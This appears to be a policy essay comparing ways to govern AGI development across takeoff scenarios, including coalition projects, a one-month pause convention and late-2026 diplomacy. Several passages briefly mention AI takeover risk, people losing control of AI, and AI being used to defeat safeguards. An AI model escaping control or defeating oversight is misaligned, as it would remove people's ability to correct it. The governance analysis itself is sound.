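No company had a large public lead in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February. According to scores from the research group Epoch AI, the record had passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December and to Anthropic in June 2026.

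Google moved closer to the top. It should have fallen behind if Anthropic's progress doubled while Google's stayed on its old trend, so perhaps AI was speeding up Google's research too, or Google spent more on chips. Keeping up might be much harder for Google if Anthropic were progressing ten times as fast.

The gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download, is larger. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best of them matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier at cybersecurity. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this lag doesn't show exactly how far behind China is, since Chinese companies may also have better models they haven't released. The American companies have unreleased models too, so their leads over one another could be larger than they appear from public scores.

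A six-month lead is worth a factor of 10 if AI progress is twice as fast as it has been recently, and a factor of 100,000 if it is ten times as fast. A coalition that started with the current American lead might therefore get far ahead of China without lengthening that lead. It would need to prevent theft and be willing to use part of the lead to make its AI safe.

### Which arrangement suits which takeoff

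Forethought describes three scenarios that it considers fairly plausible. In a gradual takeoff, AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2020–2024 until robots can build chip factories, and progress becomes extremely fast only later. In an interrupted takeoff, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, but then progress slows until more chips and factories are built. In a rapid takeoff, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI helps people make chips so much faster that there is no noticeable pause.

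The arguments for each form of development apply to these scenarios roughly as follows:

| | Gradual | Interrupted | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Best: rivals stay close and regulators can keep up | Good if the leader has to share nearly its best models | Weak: one company could leave its rivals and regulators behind |
| National project | Weak: it would encourage a race for little benefit | Moderate: it still needs allied chip technology | Quick to set up, but with few checks on its leaders |
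| Coalition project | Moderate: it would give up competition to prevent an unlikely danger | Best or close to it: members control what the leader needs next | Best way to build AGI if its safeguards hold |
| Global project | Increasingly useful as factories become important | Useful after the surge if China is willing to join | Inclusive, but probably too slow to make decisions |
| Halt | Can wait for clearer signs of danger | Useful before the surge and during the slowdown | Best if people probably couldn't control the AI, but must start early |

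Regulated companies do best in a gradual takeoff because competition still works and regulators have years to correct their mistakes. Merging the companies would give up these advantages to prevent one project from dominating the world. Such dominance is unlikely while a three-month lead is worth only a factor of 1.8.

The comparison could change once robots start building factories. Power would then depend on energy, mining and construction as well as AI research, and China could overtake a coalition of richer democracies. If governments still wanted a joint project, it would make more sense to include China. Or they could agree on common rules instead, since many countries would already have enough industry to stop any one of them from dominating.

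In an interrupted takeoff, the case for a coalition is stronger because the leader would soon need other countries' help. If the United States had the best software but couldn't make much better chips without the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, those countries could insist on a share of control. Their role in making chips would give them leverage even if kill switches failed or the United States ignored their votes.

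Companies could also do well if the law required the leader to sell its rivals nearly up-to-date models during the surge. Once the leader slowed down, the others would catch up. The most dangerous time would be the few months before they did, when the leader might sabotage them or persuade its government to ban them. If it did neither, the slowdown would give governments time to set up a coalition they had failed to create earlier.

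A rapid takeoff removes most of the advantages of having companies develop AGI. A company with a small lead could become far more capable than its competitors before regulators could finish writing new rules. With its AI's help, it might also no longer need outside investors or new chips. The realistic options would then be a national project, a coalition or a halt.

A coalition would be better than a national project at preventing one leader from seizing power, provided the allies could stop the United States from taking over. It would also need to let its managers make urgent safety decisions without a vote. If it merged several companies, it would make the takeoff faster. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, a project with three times the chips would improve its software about 1.9 times as fast. The members would be better prepared than before only if they used some of that extra speed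 for safety.

The earlier formula for comparing a coalition with a national project shows why a faster takeoff doesn't always favour the coalition. With invented numbers, the result is the chance of domination times the reduction in risk, minus the coalition's cost:

| Takeoff | Chance of domination | Reduction in risk of autocracy | Cost of a coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 5% | 15 points | 1 | −0.25 |
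| Interrupted | 25% | 15 points | 3 | +0.75 |
| Rapid, safeguards hold | 70% | 15 points | 8 | +2.5 |
| Rapid, safeguards fail | 70% | 5 points | 8 | −4.5 |

The coalition gains most from a rapid takeoff if its safeguards hold and loses most if they fail. With these numbers, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk of autocracy by at least 11.4 percentage points to outweigh the drawbacks. The faster AI improves, the less time the allies have to test the safeguards and the sooner someone could use AI to defeat them. An interrupted takeoff may therefore be less risky for a coalition than a rapid one.

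A faster takeoff strengthens the case for a halt more clearly, because a project that discovered a problem might not be able to stop in time. But the halt would have to begin before the takeoff, when many people would still doubt that a rapid one was coming.

Governments won't know in advance which scenario they are in. They could leave development to companies for now and agree to merge or halt the leading projects if progress passed a certain speed. Anthropic's safety policy already has such a threshold, set at about twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed this threshold. In early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

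For such a plan to work, inspectors would need continuous access to the companies' internal data, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted. Occasional inspections like METR's would be too slow. At ten times the recent pace, AI would make two years' worth of progress during an eleven-week assessment.

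## Whether governments could agree in time

A coalition project would need a treaty, and treaties take much longer than eleven weeks. A fast takeoff could make the coalition most valuable but also leave the least time to form it.

In the invented figures comparing a coalition with a national project, the coalition came out 2.5 units ahead in a rapid takeoff if its safeguards held, and 0.75 units ahead in an interrupted one. If governments had a 10% chance of forming the coalition in time in a rapid takeoff and a 60% chance in an interrupted one, the expected gain from trying would be 0.25 units in the rapid takeoff and 0.45 in the interrupted one. The slower, interrupted takeoff would therefore give them more reason to try.

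### How long comparable agreements took

| Agreement | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's first treaty | US law committing to a global system, August 1962 | Signature, August 1964 | 24 months |
| Intelsat's second treaty | First conference, February 1969 | In force, February 1973 | 48 months |
| UN Charter | Declaration by the four main Allies, October 1943 | In force, October 1945 | 24 months |
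| CERN | Provisional organisation, 1952 | Permanent organisation, September 1954 | 2–3 years |

An intelligence explosion could fit three years of AI progress into four months. Governments took four months just to ratify the UN Charter after signing it. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrived in December 2027, governments that had opened talks a year earlier and moved as fast as Intelsat's founders would not sign an agreement until a year after it arrived.

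Intelsat's first treaty was negotiated quickly for three reasons, according to Forethought. The United States was in a hurry because of the space race and AT&T's plans. It also kept the group small. Within a month of passing the law, it had decided to leave out the United Nations and developing countries, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall the talks. The Europeans then negotiated as a bloc, which further reduced the number of negotiating parties. Finally, the parties left their hardest disagreements for the second treaty.

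MacAskill's design copies the satellite project's small group and temporary treaty. But the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, so they might hold out for better terms, and the talks could take longer.

The UN Charter shows that preparation can greatly shorten a conference. Fifty countries finished the text in San Francisco in two months, from April to June 1945, but the US State Department had begun planning in 1939, as van der Merwe and Hadshar recount in *Research note on the UN Charter*. A special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months from early 1942, and by the end of 1943 its draft had a general assembly, a court and a small council in which the great powers had vetoes. Roosevelt also brought Republicans into the planning early, because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations.

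MacAskill published his draft treaty partly so that governments would have a starting point if an event suddenly changed their minds. That saves some time, but a researcher's draft can't replace 45 meetings of officials who know what their governments will accept.

The Charter also shows the risk of preparing too early. Governments signed it 20 days before the first nuclear test, when hardly any of the delegates knew about the bomb. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but Soviet opposition had defeated it by the end of the year. By then the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was developing one.

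### What the United States would gain

Forethought's note on what an international project should look like lists several benefits for the United States. Its allies would share the cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if their own countries had a say, and some of the best American researchers might be more willing to accept strict security. The United States could also get advanced chips first, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and get its partners to stop supplying rivals.

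MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. If the countries that receive the reserved 10% paid nothing for it, the other owners would cover the full cost, and the American share would be 52/90, or about $580 billion. This would save the US government $420 billion only if it had already decided to pay for the run itself. At present, companies and their investors pay for nearly all frontier training.

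Securing the supply chain is a better reason for the United States to join, though it may be able to do that without sharing any votes. It already leads Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain partnership. At the partnership's second summit in June 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg argued that countries shouldn't try to build every layer of the technology within their own borders, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). An ally that accepts this argument and keeps supplying chips and machines gives up its main source of bargaining power.

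### Could the allies insist?

The allies could also threaten to make a solo American project harder. MacAskill lists possible threats ranging from withholding chips and chip-making machines to cyberattacks and war. He admits many seem unlikely today, but thinks countries would behave very differently if they expected another country's AGI to leave them powerless.

A boycott of chips and machines is the allies' most serious threat, but it works slowly. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better hardware and higher spending have together multiplied the computing power used in training by about 3.75 a year. If a boycott stopped that growth completely, the United States would have about 1.9 times less computing power for training after six months than it would have had otherwise, and 14 times less after two years. If a software explosion made algorithms a thousand times better within those six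 months, the loss would hardly matter. The allies would therefore have to start the boycott well before the explosion, when they would be least sure that they needed it.

They could threaten to sell to China instead. This would alarm Washington, which tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026. It would also be dangerous for the countries making the threat, because Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands and Germany rely on the United States through NATO.

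If the allies closed their markets to American AI, they would hurt companies that need revenue to buy chips, but their own citizens would lose the best products. A ban on working for American projects might just lead researchers to emigrate. Military threats are the least credible, because Britain is the only one of the eight other founders with nuclear weapons, and it gets the missiles that carry them from the United States.

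The allies might instead start a rival project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI". European governments considered a similar threat before joining Intelsat, then realised they didn't have the technology and settled for the best deal they could get. Today's allies would have the same problem if AGI were a year or two away, but with ten years they might build something competitive. Meanwhile, they could buy large numbers of chips and offer to use them only in a joint project. This is more believable than a threat to boycott, because the chips would be useful to them whatever the United States decided.

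MacAskill argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little. If a boycott would hurt the United States 20 times as much as joining, American leaders should join even if they see only slightly more than a 5% chance that the allies would carry it out. But this assumes that joining would do the United States little harm. A president who expects superintelligence to decide who runs the world could see letting four smaller countries block its use as an enormous concession. If joining seemed half as harmful as a boycott, the chance that the allies would follow through would have to be above 50%.

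Any threat would be stronger if the allies made it together, and MacAskill suggests that they form their own coalition before approaching the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Intelsat, however, is evidence that persuasion would work better than threats. The United States committed to a shared system without consulting its allies, and without much pressure from them, because sharing suited its own aims.

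### What American leaders expect

MacAskill describes two scenarios. In one, American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity, flight or the internet. Cost-sharing would then be one of the better arguments for a joint project, and most of the allies' threats would seem absurd. In the other, the leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously. They think algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or the economy might start doubling every year.

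He thinks an international project is more likely in the second scenario, because the United States would give up much more for much larger gains. But he thinks the first scenario is more likely overall, so he suggests making political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion could happen soon.

That could backfire, because the belief that makes a boycott plausible also makes sabotage and missile strikes plausible. It could also persuade a president to go ahead alone.

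The allies might even get better terms from a president who isn't convinced that an intelligence explosion is coming. Someone who thinks of AGI as the next internet has little reason to fight over who can veto the release of a superintelligence, but also has little reason to set up a joint project at all. So the best time to negotiate may be when American leaders think an explosion is likely enough to plan for, but are not yet confident that they would win and stay in control.

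### A one-month convention

MacAskill has another proposal that asks for less in advance. Governments wouldn't have to agree now on who should build AGI, only on when to stop and discuss it. It would work like this:

1. Governments define a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. AI tests, investment and economic data serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts decides when AI has crossed it.
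2. The United States promises beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month when that happens.
3. During the month it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and don't steal model weights or commit other aggressive acts.
4. The delegates draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient.
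5. If a month is too short, they can extend the pause or postpone particular decisions, such as who may claim resources in space.

The United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter was largely American and whose membership was partly a reward to the Allies for fighting on the same side.

The threshold has to come early enough that AI can't yet take over and no country is far ahead of the rest, so that threats to withhold machines or steal weights still give other countries some leverage. It also has to come late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion coming and AI can help with the negotiations. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, there might be no such moment. MacAskill thinks a takeoff that fast is very unlikely and expects one that speeds up over months or a few years.

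Economic data would probably reveal a software explosion too late, because one could happen inside a few companies before it had much effect on growth or employment. The speed of AI research is a better signal but harder to measure. Suppose governments had set their threshold at a doubling of that speed, roughly as Anthropic's safety policy does. By METR's very uncertain estimate, Anthropic had roughly reached that threshold by October 2026. The panel would have had to decide, based on that estimate, whether to stop the whole American industry.

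A false alarm would waste a month and make the next alarm less convincing. But at ten times the recent pace, waiting another month for better evidence would allow ten months' worth of progress. Two thresholds would make sense, a low one at which officials start drafting treaties and a higher one at which the pause begins.

A month is very short for so many treaties. The San Francisco conference took twice as long to finish a single charter that the great powers had already mostly agreed on. AI could draft texts and look for compromises in hours, but it couldn't give a delegate permission to accept them. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The convention could succeed only if governments did most of the work before it started, as MacAskill expects they would once they knew it was coming. Even then, the treaties would probably not be in force when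 the month ended, so the United States would have to extend the pause or promise to follow them in the meantime.

### If others do not pause

A country that refused to pause would lose its place at the convention but gain a month on the United States. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. If progress were ten times as fast as it has been recently and the rival were on the same path, a six-month lead would mean having 100,000 times as much effective compute, and a five-month lead about 15,000 times as much. Cutting a three-month lead to two months would reduce the advantage from 316 times to 46 times. The United States could stay ahead after one such pause, but probably not after a series of them.

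The month would also allow more time for theft. MacAskill hopes that most countries would expect to gain more from helping to write the treaties than from stealing or attacking, and that this would give the United States good reason to hold the convention. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion that might remove them from power.

The pause would have to cover every American developer, because any developer that continued for a month could move ahead of the others. The government would also need to define what counts as a pause. If companies stopped large training runs but kept thousands of AI researchers looking for better algorithms, much of the explosion would continue.

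Enforcement is a harder problem, because once the month was over, the United States might soon be too powerful for anyone to make it keep its promises. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, since it would be giving up only a small part of an enormous gain, or that the convention could require all further development to take place in an international project. The second option would use the convention to create a coalition while the allies still had some leverage, but delegates would have one month to settle the project's voting rules, sites and security. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

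### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments were discussing AI more than ever, but almost entirely as something to regulate or share the benefits of.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would have four parts: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

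Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

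The Trump administration has been the most reluctant. At the Pax Silica summit, Helberg rejected a global framework for governing AI and called for partnerships among free-market economies instead. In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts this even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz points out that they hadn't said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts still thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according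 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes this account to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who added that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but gives no details.

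American policy has continued to rely on voluntary arrangements with companies since the November midterm elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials met the companies that had signed Trump's safety accord in early December and set a deadline for an external auditor. An auditor could eventually produce the kind of evidence a convention's expert panel would need, but the accord is a domestic measure.

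China has set up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July and which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its founding agreement says that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, according to Chinese state media (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the members and notes that the body is outside the UN system. China also accepts the idea of oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

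### Agreeing on rules and building together

None of these initiatives would have governments build AGI together. An agreement on rules is easier to reach because each country keeps its own companies, chips and models. Governments in a joint project would have to decide who pays, who votes, where the data centres go and who can see the weights. They would also have to stop their own companies from competing with the project.

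Rules could still save time later. Inspectors who had spent a year checking companies against a common standard could do similar work for a coalition or a halt, and an incident channel could help prevent a war if one side misunderstood what the other was doing. But governments might sign the rules and feel they had dealt with the problem.

The rules under discussion also do little about concentration of power. The principle that humans must stay in control doesn't specify which humans, so a dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would satisfy it. The Manchester Compact's outside experts might expose a company hiding dangerous work, but they would have no vote on how anyone used the AI. Smaller members of a coalition would have a vote, but so far no initiative has asked the United States to give them one.
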